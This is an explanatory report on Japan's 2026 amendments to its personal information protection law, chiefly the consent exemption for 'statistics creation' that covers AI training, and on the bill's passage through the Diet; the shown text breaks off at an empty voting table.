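# Japan's 2026 privacy law amendments for AI: how they passed and how people responded

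## Japan's privacy law and the new exemption for statistics and AI

On 10 July 2026 Japan's parliament, the Diet, amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), the country's general privacy law. The amending law, Act No. 56 of 2026 (the 2026 Act), lets organisations share personal data without the consent of the people it describes, and collect sensitive data that is already public, provided they use the data only for "statistics creation", a legal term that can include AI development. Most of the dispute is about the sharing. Masayuki Watanabe (渡邉, 2026), in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a law firm's commentary on the promulgated Act, reports that the government acknowledged in the Diet that even unpublished medical histories with names on them can be shared this way. The government defends the exemption by saying that the results must have no link to any individual. Critics,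 including the office of the opposition politician Ryo Koriyama (郡山りょう事務所, 2026), object that data could start to circulate without the involvement of the person concerned. The exemption has not yet taken effect, but must do so by 16 July 2028.

### The APPI and its regulator

Japan enacted the APPI in 2003 and brought it fully into force in 2005. A 2015 amendment required the government to review the law every three years in light of technology, new industries and practice abroad, and the first resulting revision passed in 2020, according to the communications ministry's *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律について* (2021). The 2026 Act also came out of this review cycle. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), is an independent body that at first supervised mainly companies. A 2021 reform extended its supervision to the public sector, as the Commission's secretariat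 explained in *令和３年改正個人情報保護法について* (2022).

Under Article 1, the law protects the rights and interests of individuals while taking into account the usefulness of personal information, including its value for new industries. Article 2(1), in the published extract of the Act, *個人情報の保護に関する法律（抜粋）* (2003), defines personal information as information about a living individual that identifies that person, for example by name or date of birth, or that would do so if matched with other readily available information. A purchase record showing only a loyalty-card number is therefore personal information in a shop that also keeps the list of cardholders. Once an organisation arranges such information in a searchable database, the APPI calls it personal data, and the main rules on sharing apply to it.

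Sensitive personal information (literally "special care-required" information) includes race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime. These details can expose people to discrimination or prejudice if others learn of them. "Personal-related information", such as browsing histories, location trails and advertising identifiers, concerns a living person but does not identify anyone to the organisation that holds it.

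The APPI also applies to foreign companies that handle information about individuals in Japan in connection with goods or services they provide there, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information*. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the first question is generally what legal ground supports a given use of data, but under the APPI it matters more whether a business keeps to its stated purpose, and whether it passes data to others or sends it abroad, as the lawyer Takashi Nakazaki explains in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*. A company can collect a customer's ordinary details without asking permission, and needs consent only at particular points. The 2026 Act changes the rules at several of these points, and two matter most for AI development.

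### Two consent rules

Article 20(2) requires an organisation to get a person's consent before acquiring sensitive personal information about them. One of the rule's exceptions already covered information that the person concerned, a public body or a news organisation had published, but not what a stranger had posted about someone else's illness.

Article 27(1) requires prior consent before an organisation hands personal data to another organisation, which the APPI calls third-party provision. Exceptions include transfers that another law requires and transfers needed to protect life, health or property when consent is hard to get. Under Article 27(5)(i), a contractor who processes data on a client's behalf does not count as a third party, so a company can send its customer file to a data-processing firm without the customers' consent. The company must supervise the contractor, and the contractor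 may use the data only for the contracted work.

Neither rule had a general exception for analysis. A hospital that wanted to give patient records to a software developer had to obtain consent, anonymise the records, or find a more specific law that allowed the transfer.

### AI training before 2026

These rules predate large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text that programs called crawlers copy from the web. Such text inevitably contains sensitive personal information. Watanabe (渡邉), Koshida (越田) and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, list illness diaries on blogs, statements of faith on social media, criminal records in news reports and details of disabilities on support groups' websites. The old exception for self-published and press material covers only some of this information, and a crawler going through billions of pages cannot identify which. The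 lawyers call asking everyone for consent physically impossible.

The Commission took a position in June 2023. In a warning dated 1 June, which it published the next day, it told the two OpenAI companies behind ChatGPT not to acquire sensitive personal information without consent, whether about users or anyone else, unless an exception in Article 20(2) applied. As Watanabe and colleagues set it out, the warning made four demands about collecting data for machine learning:

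1. Take steps to keep sensitive personal information out of what the company collects.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce whatever sensitive information has got in anyway.
3. If some still turns up, delete it or make the individuals unidentifiable as soon as possible, and before processing the material into a training dataset.
4. Stop collecting from a particular site or third party when the person concerned or the Commission asks for this, unless there is a legitimate reason to refuse.

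OpenAI was also not to handle any sensitive information in prompts from users who had opted out of machine learning, again unless it had a legitimate reason.

The Commission issued the warning as guidance under Article 147, not as an order. The second and third demands also imply that some sensitive data will be collected, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that forbids acquiring it. A company that filtered diligently could cite the warning as a sort of working standard, but it could not be sure that the original crawl was lawful. The Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* identifies this as one of two doubts that the reform seems meant to settle. The other is whether, under Article 27(1), an AI provider that receives a client's data counts as the client's contractor, so that no consent is necessary, or as a third party.

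### What counts as statistics creation

The 2026 Act does not mention generative AI. Its exemption depends on a new definition of "statistics creation" (Nakazaki translates the term as "statistical processing"), added to the APPI as Article 2(13). In close paraphrase, statistics creation means producing information about the trends or characteristics of a large body of information as a whole, either by making statistics or by otherwise extracting information about its elements and classifying, comparing or analysing it. The product must not be information about an individual, and the activity must be of a kind that the Commission's rules specify as carrying little risk to people's rights and interests.

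Watanabe splits this into five tests and gives each a passing and a failing example:

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The input is a large body of information | Purchase trends of 100,000 people | One person's creditworthiness |
| The method is extraction, classification, comparison or similar analysis | Sorting by age group or region | Compiling a profile of a person |
| The output describes trends or characteristics | Patterns of disease or consumption | A guess at one person's medical history |
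| The output is not information about an individual | A statistical table, a general-purpose AI model | A personal score or rating |
| The risk to individuals is low, under the Commission's rules | Anonymous statistical analysis | Analysis for discrimination, selection or solicitation |

The examples are one lawyer's and, unlike the tests, do not come from the statute. At least one example is open to challenge, because the two sides disagree about whether a trained model really contains no information about individuals. The content of the fifth test is not settled, because the Commission has not yet written the rules. So far there is a draft overview of what the rules will cover, listed on the e-Gov Data Portal as *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026).

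The definition does not contain the word "AI". The view that AI development can qualify rests on what the government told the Diet, and that statement does not cover every stage of building an AI system. On Watanabe's reading, a developer that trains a model on general patterns in a mass of data may well qualify. A tool that estimates a person's health risks and shows them the result needs careful thought, and a tool that scores job applicants is in principle outside the definition. His test is whether the output comes back to a particular individual, regardless of what the developer calls the project. This seems a fair reading of the words "excluding information about individuals", and it matches the government's statement that individual scoring and personalised advertising fall outside the definition.

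### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

Article 30-2(1) addresses the crawling problem by lifting Article 20(2)'s consent requirement for publicly available sensitive personal information. The organisation must need the information solely for statistics creation, or to pass it to someone else for that purpose, and must have published its name and a description of what it intends to do.

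To count as "publicly available", information must be public when the organisation collects it. The term covers an illness that someone mentions on an open profile or in a newspaper interview. It does not cover the same fact taken from a closed database, even if the fact also appears on the open web, because the test depends on how the organisation obtained the information. It probably also excludes information that its author took down before the organisation collected it.

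The organisation must keep the notice published and accurate for as long as it handles the data (Article 30-2(2) and (3)). It must announce substantive changes in advance, but can announce a change of company name promptly afterwards. This is demanding for AI developers because their datasets and purposes change during development, and they may keep training data for years. It is also unclear how much detail the notice needs, which the Commission will have to decide. Watanabe and colleagues ask whether "pre-training a large language model" would be enough, or whether a developer would have to describe the categories and sources of its data, which it may regard as trade secrets.

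The 2023 warning's central prohibition, on acquiring sensitive data without consent, no longer applies where a company meets the conditions of the new exemption. Watanabe and colleagues argue that the warning's four practical demands remain as guidance, because Article 30-2(1) covers only data that the organisation needs to handle and does not permit it to go looking for people's illnesses. That is a plausible inference from the word "need", but a developer could argue that the demand to strip out sensitive data before training loses its basis once collecting the data is lawful.

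### Sharing between organisations

Article 30-2(5) goes further. An organisation may give personal information to another without consent if:

- the recipient needs the information for statistics creation and has no other purpose for it;
- the recipient is a business under the APPI or a public body (one abroad must have data-protection arrangements that meet the Commission's standards);
- both parties have published both their names and a description of the statistics creation;
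- the parties have agreed, in writing or in an electronic record, that the transfer takes place under this provision.

If these conditions are met, the consent rule in Article 27(1) does not apply, and neither does Article 18, which otherwise limits a business to using data for the purposes it has specified.

Article 30-2(5) does not require the information to be public, so it covers unpublished medical histories. Watanabe warns practitioners not to confuse it with Article 30-2(1), which covers sensitive information only if it is publicly available. The government also told the Diet that it would not restrict in advance the kinds of information that organisations can share, or impose a general duty to process the data before handing it over. Whether hospitals should have to remove patients' names before sharing data became a separate controversy.

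The published notice replaces consent, but it gives the individual much less control. Seeing such a notice does not by itself entitle a person to make the holder leave their information out, according to an answer the responsible minister gave in the House of Representatives, the lower house, on 12 May 2026. Watanabe (渡邉) records the answer in a set of slides on the promulgated Act, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (2026).

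A parallel provision, Article 31-3, covers personal-related information, such as browsing histories that a website operator holds under cookie numbers and cannot link to names. If an AI developer can link them to names through matching user accounts, the existing Article 31 requires the operator to check that the people concerned have consented before it hands the histories over. Article 31-3 allows the transfer without consent for statistics creation, on nearly the same conditions of purpose, notice and agreement. It also holds the recipient to the same limits afterwards, so that nobody can avoid them by transferring the data before names are attached.

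### Limits after the transfer

A business may ordinarily change its purpose for using personal information if the new purpose is reasonably related to the old one, but this does not apply to data under the statistics exemption. Article 30-2(4) limits an organisation that has collected publicly available sensitive information to the use it announced, and Article 30-2(9) does the same for an organisation that has received data from another. Even within one company, moving the data from the research department to the sales department can be a violation.

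A company that receives records under the exemption cannot use the exemption again to give them to another company. Article 30-2(10) also bars it from passing the personal data on by other means, except where the law specifically allows it. The recipient must keep its own notice up to date (Article 30-2(6) to (8)) and keep the data secure (Article 30-2(14)). When the recipient is abroad, the sender must ensure that equivalent protection continues and publish information about it (Article 30-2(13)).

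Watanabe's slogan for the design is that it opens the entrance and strengthens the exit. This accurately describes the text of the law, which relaxes only the consent requirement and sets stricter rules for what happens next than those for an ordinary transfer. But most breaches of those rules would happen inside the recipient's own systems, where the people whose data is used cannot see them.

### An example: three retailers and an AI developer

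Services that pool several companies' data to show market trends are spreading across industries, according to *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法（修正版）* (2026) by Watanabe's firm, Miyake (三宅法律事務所). In an invented example, a supermarket chain, a pharmacy chain and a hardware chain each hold loyalty-card records with the customer's name, the item, the branch and the time of purchase. They want an AI developer to train a model on all three sets.

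Under the old rules, the retailers could ask every cardholder for consent, which is unworkable with a few million customers. They could anonymise the records, at some cost and with some loss of detail. Or each chain could hire the developer as its contractor. That would allow three separate analyses, but the retailers want their records combined, and Watanabe treats combining several clients' records as going beyond a contractor's task.

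Under the exemption, each chain and the developer publish a notice that names them both and describes the project. They sign agreements that refer to Article 30-2(5), and the chains can then share their records with the developer. The developer trains a model that uses the weather forecast to predict how many umbrellas or packets of cold medicine a branch will sell in a given week. This prediction qualifies because it is information about a trend in a large body of data, not about any individual shopper, assuming that the Commission's rules include this kind of analysis.

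The exemption can cover named records, but the government told the Diet that a provider acts unlawfully if it carelessly sends names that are plainly unnecessary for the statistics and easy to delete. The three chains would have trouble justifying leaving names in, because a demand forecast doesn't need them and deleting a column from a sales table takes seconds. Forecasts based on very few customers are also a problem. If one branch sells a certain medicine to a single regular customer, a forecast for that medicine at that branch is very nearly a forecast of that customer's purchases. Watanabe lists output this fine-grained among the things that remain hard to justify under the exemption.

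Now suppose the developer uses the same records to score every cardholder from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to defect to a competitor, so that the chains can send coupons to those likely to leave. A score is information about an individual, so producing it is not statistics creation and the exemption does not apply, even though the companies and data are the same and much of the code may be too. Mentioning the scores in the published notice would not change this, because a notice cannot widen the definition in Article 2(13). If the notice mentioned only forecasts, the developer would also breach Article 30-2(9). Linking one shopper's purchases across the three chains is also on Watanabe's list of processing that is unlikely to be acceptable. If a fourth retailer offers to buy the pooled records, the developer has to refuse.

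### The rest of the 2026 Act

The exemption is one part of a long law that also amends the statutes on Japan's national ID numbers and on medical data for research. Most of the other provisions tighten the rules, but those on breach notices and consent relax them. The table uses Watanabe's article numbers for the promulgated Act. The International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* gives the same numbers for the new consent exceptions.

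| Subject | Articles | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 | 35(9)–(10), 40-2, 58-3 | Parents or other legal representatives give consent and receive notices. Families can ask a business to stop using a child's data, with some exceptions. Businesses must give priority to the child's best interests. |
| Facial-feature data | 16(5), 21-2, 27(2), 35(7)–(8) | Businesses must tell people that they handle it, and why. People can demand that they stop, with some exceptions, even where nobody has broken the law. |
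| Contractors | 30-3, 58-2 | Contractors have a direct duty not to use a client's data beyond the job. Purely mechanical processing under a detailed contract escapes some of the APPI's other duties. |
| Breach notices | 26(2) | A business can skip notifying the people affected, and take substitute measures, where this is unlikely to leave their interests unprotected. |
| Other consent exceptions | 16(9), 18(3), 20(2), 27(1) | No consent is necessary where the use clearly does not go against the person's wishes, or where there are reasonable grounds for not asking in matters such as public health. Hospitals count as research institutions. |
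| Administrative fines | 148-3 to 148-17 | The Commission can order a business to pay over its gains from certain serious violations affecting more than 1,000 people. |

The rule on contractors matters for AI because it limits when they can train models on their clients' data. A software company that processes a client's customer records might want to train its own general-purpose model on them and call this "service improvement". The old law dealt with this mainly through the client's duty to supervise the company. Under Article 30-3, the company itself breaks the law unless the training is necessary for the job it was hired to do. To use the data for its own model, it needs another legal basis. The statistics exemption is an obvious candidate, but it requires public notice.

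Facial-feature data means the measurements of eyes, nose and mouth that let software recognise someone. Ordinary photographs do not count, and neither does data from a camera that only estimates how crowded a station is. Watanabe thinks a sign saying only that facial recognition is in use will not satisfy Article 21-2, which also requires the operator's identity, the purpose and the way to make a request. There is also a new exception for uses that do not go against a person's wishes. The standard example is a booking site that passes a guest's details to the hotel.

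Other provisions deal with the trade in contact lists. Articles 2(8) and 31-2 create a category for phone numbers, email addresses and other details for contacting a person, and prohibit acquiring them by deceit or using them in ways likely to encourage illegal or improper acts. Article 180 makes it a crime to obtain personal information by deception, violence or similar means for illicit gain or to cause harm, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen.

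Some penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027. The main provisions, including the statistics exemption and the administrative fines, take effect on a date the cabinet will set, no later than 16 July 2028. Until then, Articles 20(2) and 27(1) apply in their old form, so retailers that pool named customer records with an AI developer still need consent or one of the older exceptions.

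## From the Commission's review to the cabinet bill, 2023 to April 2026

The Commission and the cabinet took almost two and a half years to prepare the bill, and its emphasis changed in that time. The Commission's interim report of June 2024 put the use of data without consent third of three main subjects, after protecting individuals and supervising companies. The Commission's policy paper of January 2026 moved it to first, and by then the cabinet had made the amendment part of its plan for AI.

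The three-year period for the review began on 1 April 2022, when the 2020 amendment took full effect. The Commission started the review before that period ended. Most of the dates below come from the chronology in the Commission's policy paper, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | The Commission opens the review and starts hearing from interested groups |
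| 21 February 2024 | It publishes a list of topics |
| 27 June 2024 | It publishes the interim report and takes public comments until 29 July |
| July to December 2024 | An expert panel discusses fines and group lawsuits, and reports on 25 December |
| 22 January 2025 | The Commission redraws its list of issues |
| 5 February to 5 March 2025 | It publishes its proposals, including the one to drop consent for statistics |
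| 13 June 2025 | The cabinet adopts several policies that call for an amendment bill |
| 23 December 2025 | The cabinet adopts the AI Basic Plan, which repeats the call |
| 9 January 2026 | The Commission publishes its policy paper |
| 7 April 2026 | The cabinet approves the bill and sends it to the Diet |

### The interim report and the expert panel

The interim report's first heading, on protecting individuals, covered children's data, the trade in personal data and remedies for people whose rights a company had violated. The second covered fines, orders, criminal penalties and breach reports. Under the third, on support for data use, the Commission asked when companies should be able to use data without consent. As it later explained in a paper of 22 January 2025, it had looked to benefit to society and the public interest, the ideas behind the APPI's existing exceptions. This approach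 gave a retailer little basis for using data without consent to forecast umbrella sales.

The public consultation drew 2,448 comments from 72 organisations and 1,659 individuals. Generative AI was the subject of 1,486 comments, compared with 150 on children's data and 52 on fines. These counts don't show which side commenters took. In its September 2024 response, the Commission stressed the dangers more than the opportunities. It said that profiling and businesses built on big data were raising the risk to individuals, so the rules needed updating.

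A separate panel was already considering administrative fines and group lawsuits, in which a consumer organisation asks a court to stop a violation or to award compensation to the many people it has harmed. According to a commentary by the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025), the interim report singled out both topics as having large effects on businesses and individuals and needing more work to build agreement. The panel, whose remit included whether either reform was necessary at all, met seven times but did not settle the matter. In slides dated 24 April 2025, the Commission's secretariat described the panel's report as a record of the discussion so far and said that whether to introduce fines or group lawsuits needed more debate.

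### The turn of early 2025

Some of the 2024 comments had urged the Commission to go back to first principles, given how fast AI was spreading. In November and December, its secretariat interviewed 11 experts and 17 business, consumer and other organisations about four risks to individuals: being judged or sorted based on data, being approached directly, having private matters become known to others, and losing control over their data. Most considered all four relevant and wanted a balanced response, according to the secretariat's summary.

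The four risks do not apply equally to statistics. A company that only computes averages does not judge or contact anyone. But when a hospital gives a software company records that name patients, the software company's staff may be able to read them, and the patients lose some control over where their data goes. The case for an exemption therefore depends partly on which risks are considered.

Interviewees also held two views of why the law involves the individual. Some saw consent as one way a company keeps its own handling of data in order. They agreed that consent matters when a use directly affects the person and is not essential otherwise. Others saw consent as how people exercise a right to decide what happens to information about them. Some in this second group accepted that statistics with no direct effect on anyone might not need consent, while others insisted that the person should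 in principle be able to permit or refuse any use.

In the January 2025 paper the Commission built on the point where the two views came closest. Besides asking whether a use benefits the public, it would ask whether the use directly affects the individual's rights and interests. It suggested that three kinds of use might then need no consent:

- producing general results, such as statistics, that no longer correspond to particular people;
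- uses that, given how the company obtained the data, do not go against the person's wishes;
- protecting life or public health, where there is good reason not to ask.

The first of these became the statistics exemption. The Commission still accepted public benefit as a ground for exceptions, but a company could now qualify for one without showing public benefit.

The Commission then set out a detailed proposal in its paper of 5 February 2025. It argued that companies increasingly want to pool their data and analyse it together, and that statistics that no longer correspond to any particular person are unlikely to harm anyone's rights. It therefore proposed letting organisations share personal data and collect already-public sensitive information without consent, provided there was a guarantee that they would use it only for statistics. For sharing, the guarantee would be public notices,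 a written agreement and limits on the recipient, much as in the present Article 30-2.

The second premise is about the finished statistics, but the proposal also covers the records used to make them. Harmless statistics would not protect anyone if a recipient broke the agreement or lost the files, so the conditions had to address those risks.

AI entered the proposal through a footnote, which said that statistics creation "includes" AI development that can be classed as statistics creation. This is nearly circular, because it doesn't specify which AI development qualifies. Respondents asked the Commission to be more specific, but it kept the wording in its policy paper a year later.

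A further paper on 19 February covered contractors, facial-feature data and the trade in contact lists, and on 5 March the Commission published the whole set. It sent its views to experts and organisations, and 8 experts and 22 organisations had replied by 16 April, according to its summary of the replies. Many businesses welcomed the exemption, while consumer and medical bodies were among those with doubts or conditions. The Commission's chronology lists no open consultation after July 2024, so the hundreds of individuals who wrote in about generative AI did so before the Commission had worked out this proposal.

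### Why no bill came in 2025

Lawyers had expected the process to be over by then. In August 2024, 三宅法律事務所, the law firm cited in the previous section, predicted that the amendment would become law in 2025 if all went well. The law professor Fumio Shimpo also dated the amendment to 2025 in the title of 新保, *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察*, while noting that business opposition to fines had complicated the review.

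The Japan Times reported that the revision missed the 2025 ordinary session of the Diet amid strong opposition from business circles to a system involving fines. Business had already shown resistance in July 2024, when the business federation 新経済連盟 told the Commission that a review every three years did not have to lead to a new law each time.

The Commission gives no reason in its chronology. The timetable probably played a part too, because in March 2025 the Commission was still asking whether to have fines at all and had little more than a question about contractors. Even with support from business, it would have been hard to turn that into a bill within the session. But the two explanations overlap, since the fines were unsettled largely because people disagreed about them. Satoru Tezuka became the Commission's chair in May 2025. Soon afterwards, he argued in an interview with The Japan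 Times that Japan should introduce fines on profits from the misuse of personal information, and that they would help its AI industry develop.

### The cabinet takes up the reform

While the bill waited, other parts of the government were working on data policy. In December 2024 the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council, a body led from the Cabinet Secretariat, had set up a study group on rules for using data in fields such as medicine and finance. The Commission joined the group's discussions. On 13 June 2025 the cabinet adopted several plans that drew on this work, and the Commission reprinted extracts from them in the policy paper.

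The annual economic policy called for a "virtuous cycle" of data and AI, and for legislation on data use across all sectors in the next ordinary Diet session. The APPI amendment was to support that legislation. The regulatory reform plan listed the consent rules to reconsider, starting with those for statistics, under the heading of health and medical care. It also directed the Commission to prepare the enforcement rules alongside the relaxations, so that the law would be balanced as a whole. A third plan, on digital society, included fines among the possible tools but called for avoiding an undue chilling effect on business.

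These decisions committed the cabinet to submitting a bill at an early date, which the Commission could not do by itself. They also tied looser consent rules to stronger enforcement, without specifying how strong that enforcement had to be. When the cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan on 23 December, it placed the amendment among measures to accelerate the use of AI, and described the aim as making it easier to carry out AI development that counts as statistics. The plan also mentions compliance, but by then the reform had an industrial purpose that is hard to find in the interim report's headings.

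### The policy paper of January 2026

In the policy paper the Commission arranged its proposals under four pillars:

1. **Data use.** This pillar contained the statistics exemption and the other new exceptions to consent.
2. **Rules matched to risk.** This pillar contained the protections for children and facial-feature data, the new rules on contractors, and lighter duties to notify people of harmless breaches.
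3. **Misuse.** The new limits on contact details belonged here. Businesses that sell personal data under the opt-out system, which lets them do so until the person objects, would also have to check who the buyer is and what the data is for.
4. **Enforcement.** The Commission would be able to act sooner, make violators inform the people affected, and ask other companies to stop assisting a violation. Criminal penalties would increase, and the Commission would gain the administrative fine.

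The last two responded to real cases. According to the secretariat's slides, one list broker sold names to a buyer it knew would resell them to lawbreakers. In another case, a website published a map of bankrupt people's names and addresses, taken from the official gazette. The Commission ordered the operator to stop and filed a criminal complaint, but the operator ignored the order. Under the existing law, the Commission could not order the hosting company to cut off the site and had no specific legal basis even for asking it to.

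Three of the four pillars therefore mostly tightened the law. A reader who looked only at the AI Basic Plan would not guess this.

The paper also filled gaps in the 2025 proposals. The Commission had found contractors using clients' data for their own purposes, and it spelled out the direct ban on this, with exceptions for legal requirements and emergencies such as disaster relief.

A smaller change, in a footnote, matters more for AI. In early 2025, the Commission gave low risk as its reason for exempting statistics. In January 2026, it also made low risk a condition of the exemption, to be defined in its own rules. This let the Commission exclude a risky kind of AI development later, but left developers less certain about what the exemption would cover.

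The Commission shelved group lawsuits, although some respondents had called them an inseparable part of the package. It cited the state of cooperation among the parties concerned and the difficulty of fitting a law about individual rights into a system built for consumer disputes. Its secretary-general told the data study group on 27 January that harm to people's rights is not always a consumer matter, and that the Commission wanted to begin by working more closely with consumer organisations (デジタル行財政改革会議, *第16回データ利活用制度・システム検討会*, 2026). He added that the Commission had also dropped an earlier idea of fining companies whose neglect of security was the main cause of a breach, because the criteria were vague and the idea was not yet well developed.

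The Commission put off changes to how companies report breaches to it for further study, partly so that the reports could match the incident reports required by a 2025 cybersecurity law. The paper does not mention profiling or data portability (a person's ability to move their data from one service to another), though the Commission had marked both for further consideration a year earlier.

At the same meeting, the secretary-general explained how he expected the exemption to work, stressing that the final user must keep to the permitted purpose. He said there were various ways to monitor this, the first being for companies to tell the public what data they use and why, which would make them answerable for it. He described the APPI as a minimum that sector-specific laws or an industry's own rules could add to.

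### From the paper to the bill

The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026 and submitted it to the Diet the same day, after a review that Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, called longer than anticipated. In a talk on 18 February, the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura had guessed that the bill would reach the Diet in about May (板倉, 2026, *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状*). It became Bill No. 54 of the 221st Diet session, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet submitted to House of Representatives the Bill amending Act on Protection* (2026). MLex's same-day report, *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026), listed the fines and the protection of children first, followed by the easier use of sensitive data for statistics and AI training.

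The bill followed the January paper closely. It kept all four pillars, including the threshold of 1,000 people for a fine, and still left out group lawsuits. The low-risk condition moved from a footnote into the definition of statistics creation in Article 2(13).

The bill differs in scope from the January paper. The paper did not specify whether the exemption would extend to personal-related information such as browsing histories, though its loose phrase "personal data and the like" could have covered it. A respondent had asked about this in 2025, and Article 31-3 of the bill addresses it. The bill also amends the laws on national ID numbers and on medical data for research, which the paper did not discuss. 三宅法律事務所 therefore described the bill as rebuilding the whole system rather than making separate repairs.

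The drafters also coined new legal terms. According to the headings in 三宅法律事務所's commentary, facial-feature data became a kind of "specified biometric personal information", and contact details that do not identify anyone became "contactable personal-related information". A lawyer on the data study group had warned in January that the law's concepts were already becoming complicated and hard for the public to understand.

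### The companion bill on digital administration

The government sent the Diet a second bill alongside this one, on the use of data held by the state. It was a smaller measure than the options mentioned in the June 2025 plans, which were a fundamental revision of the basic law on public and private data use or a new law. 板倉 noted in February that the government would apparently have to settle for amending the digital administration law. At the study group's January meeting, the representative of Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, called the absence of a new law regrettable. He attributed it to a lack of "legislative facts", meaning evidence that a new law is necessary.

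The bill sets up a voluntary certification scheme. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outline, the prime minister first issues guidelines on priority fields and data security. A business that wants to use state data, alone or combined with private data, then submits a plan, and the responsible minister decides whether it meets the guidelines. During this check, the Commission and other agencies advise on whether the plan complies with the APPI and other laws, so the business can resolve legal doubts before it starts. A certified business can ask ministries for the data it needs, and officials told the study group that ministries would generally have to supply it. In one of their examples, a bank checks a corporate client's licences in government records instead of asking the client for copies.

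The two bills can work together. A pharmaceutical industry representative told the study group about patient records held by the health ministry and a public research agency. The patients had agreed to further use of their data, but their consent did not clearly cover use by industry. He hoped that the APPI's new exceptions would resolve the consent problem and that certification would help companies get the data.

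However, the companion bill does little for data that only private companies hold. A representative of the electronics company Hitachi asked the government to consider how to get such data shared too. Since the general data law never came, a retailer that wants to pool customer records with its competitors has to rely on the APPI amendment, especially its statistics exemption. The Commission designed that exemption as one item in a privacy review, but it now covers much of what the cabinet had planned to address in a separate law.

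The companion bill has since become law, as the title of the Cabinet Secretariat's updated outline indicates, and takes effect within 18 months of promulgation.

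## The bill in the Diet, April to July 2026

The Diet passed the bill unamended on 10 July 2026, three months after the cabinet submitted it. In the upper house, opponents proposed an amendment to remove sensitive personal information from the statistics exemption, but they lost the vote. Committees in both houses asked the government for further safeguards in non-binding supplementary resolutions.

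Most of the dates below come from the law firm 三宅法律事務所. The 12 June date comes from a motion put to the city council of Shiroi, near Tokyo (白井市議会, 2026), not from an official Diet record.

| Date | House | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | | The cabinet submits the bill |
| 12 May | Lower | A special committee questions the government |
| 14 May | Lower | The committee hears expert witnesses |
| 21 May | Lower | The committee passes the bill and adopts a 14-point resolution |
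| 26 May | Lower | The full house passes the bill |
| 12 June | Upper | The full house takes up the bill |
| 17 June | Upper | A special committee hears the government's explanation and begins questions |
| 19 June | Upper | The committee hears expert witnesses |
| 24 June | Upper | The committee asks further questions |
| 8 July | Upper | The committee rejects the amendment, passes the bill and adopts its own 14-point resolution |
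| 10 July | Upper | The full house passes the bill, which becomes law |
| 17 July | | The government promulgates it as Act No. 56 of 2026 |

### The lower house

The lower house sent the bill and its companion bill on state data to its special committee on regional revitalisation, children's policy and digital society. On 12 May, in reply to questions, the government acknowledged that the exemption covers unpublished, named medical histories. Ministries, municipalities, companies and even sole traders could all receive them. This exchange led the committees in both houses to spend most of their time over the next two months on the exemption and medical data.

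Both governing and opposition members wanted more protection than the bill contained. According to the law firm 三宅法律事務所, a member of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed issuing guidelines for medicine and other sectors, having recipients delete data they did not need, and encouraging privacy-enhancing technologies. Members of the largest opposition group, the Centrist Reform Alliance, asked that medical histories be pseudonymised as a rule. The government would not make this a general requirement, and the Alliance voted against the bill.

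The committee passed both bills on 21 May, and the full house passed the privacy bill five days later. Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* introduced it as a measure to fine malicious businesses that repeatedly break the law. When the upper house voted in July, Jiji's *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) put the looser rules for AI development first. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the May report could easily have missed the AI rules, which the committees argued about most.

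The Alliance kept up its criticism after losing. On 27 May, in another committee, its member Akira Nagatsuma accused the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, of doing whatever businesses told him, according to *「個情法」改悪* in the magazine FACTA (2026).

### The upper house and the two-week gap

The upper house examined the bill in a different special committee, on digital society and the use of AI. Its members asked again about the exemption and fines, and also about profiling (using data to infer a person's traits or behaviour). The Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗 (Akahata), reported that the party's member Mikishi Daimon called on 17 June for binding rules against human rights violations by AI. On 19 June some expert witnesses opposed the exemption or voiced concern about it (Akahata, 21 June). On 24 June Daimon asked why the government had weakened the fines and dropped group lawsuits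 (Akahata, 25 June).

The committee voted on 8 July, though a vote had seemed close in late June. The law firm 三宅法律事務所 describes the 24 June session as the questioning before the vote, and an Akahata editorial the next day warned that the bill's supporters were trying to pass it.

The reason for the delay is not documented. The parties had to draft an amendment and agree on a resolution among seven parliamentary groups, which could have taken two weeks, but other business in the Diet could equally have caused the delay. Outside parliament, the motion in Shiroi, dated 2 July, called for a rule requiring organisations always to get a person's consent before sharing that person's information.

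### The defeated amendment

The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze, a small group from Okinawa, proposed the upper-house amendment. It would have kept the statistics exemption but excluded sensitive personal information from it. The committee rejected it on 8 July and then passed the government's bill, according to the law firm 三宅法律事務所.

Under the change, the retailers in the earlier example could still have pooled named purchase records, because the APPI does not treat an ordinary shopping history as sensitive personal information. But a hospital would have needed consent or another exception to give medical histories to an AI developer.

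The amendment would probably have affected crawling too. Article 30-2(1) applies only to sensitive information that is already public, which it lets organisations collect. If the sponsors meant to exclude all sensitive information from the exemption, that provision would have had no purpose. Companies that train language models on web text would then have been subject again to the old consent rule and the Commission's 2023 warning. The sponsors could have protected hospital records without affecting the crawling provision by limiting the exclusion to unpublished information, which was the subject of the question on 12 May.

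### Who voted how

The LDP governs in coalition with the Japan Innovation Party. The Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, a small party focused on technology, are in opposition but supported the bill.

| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
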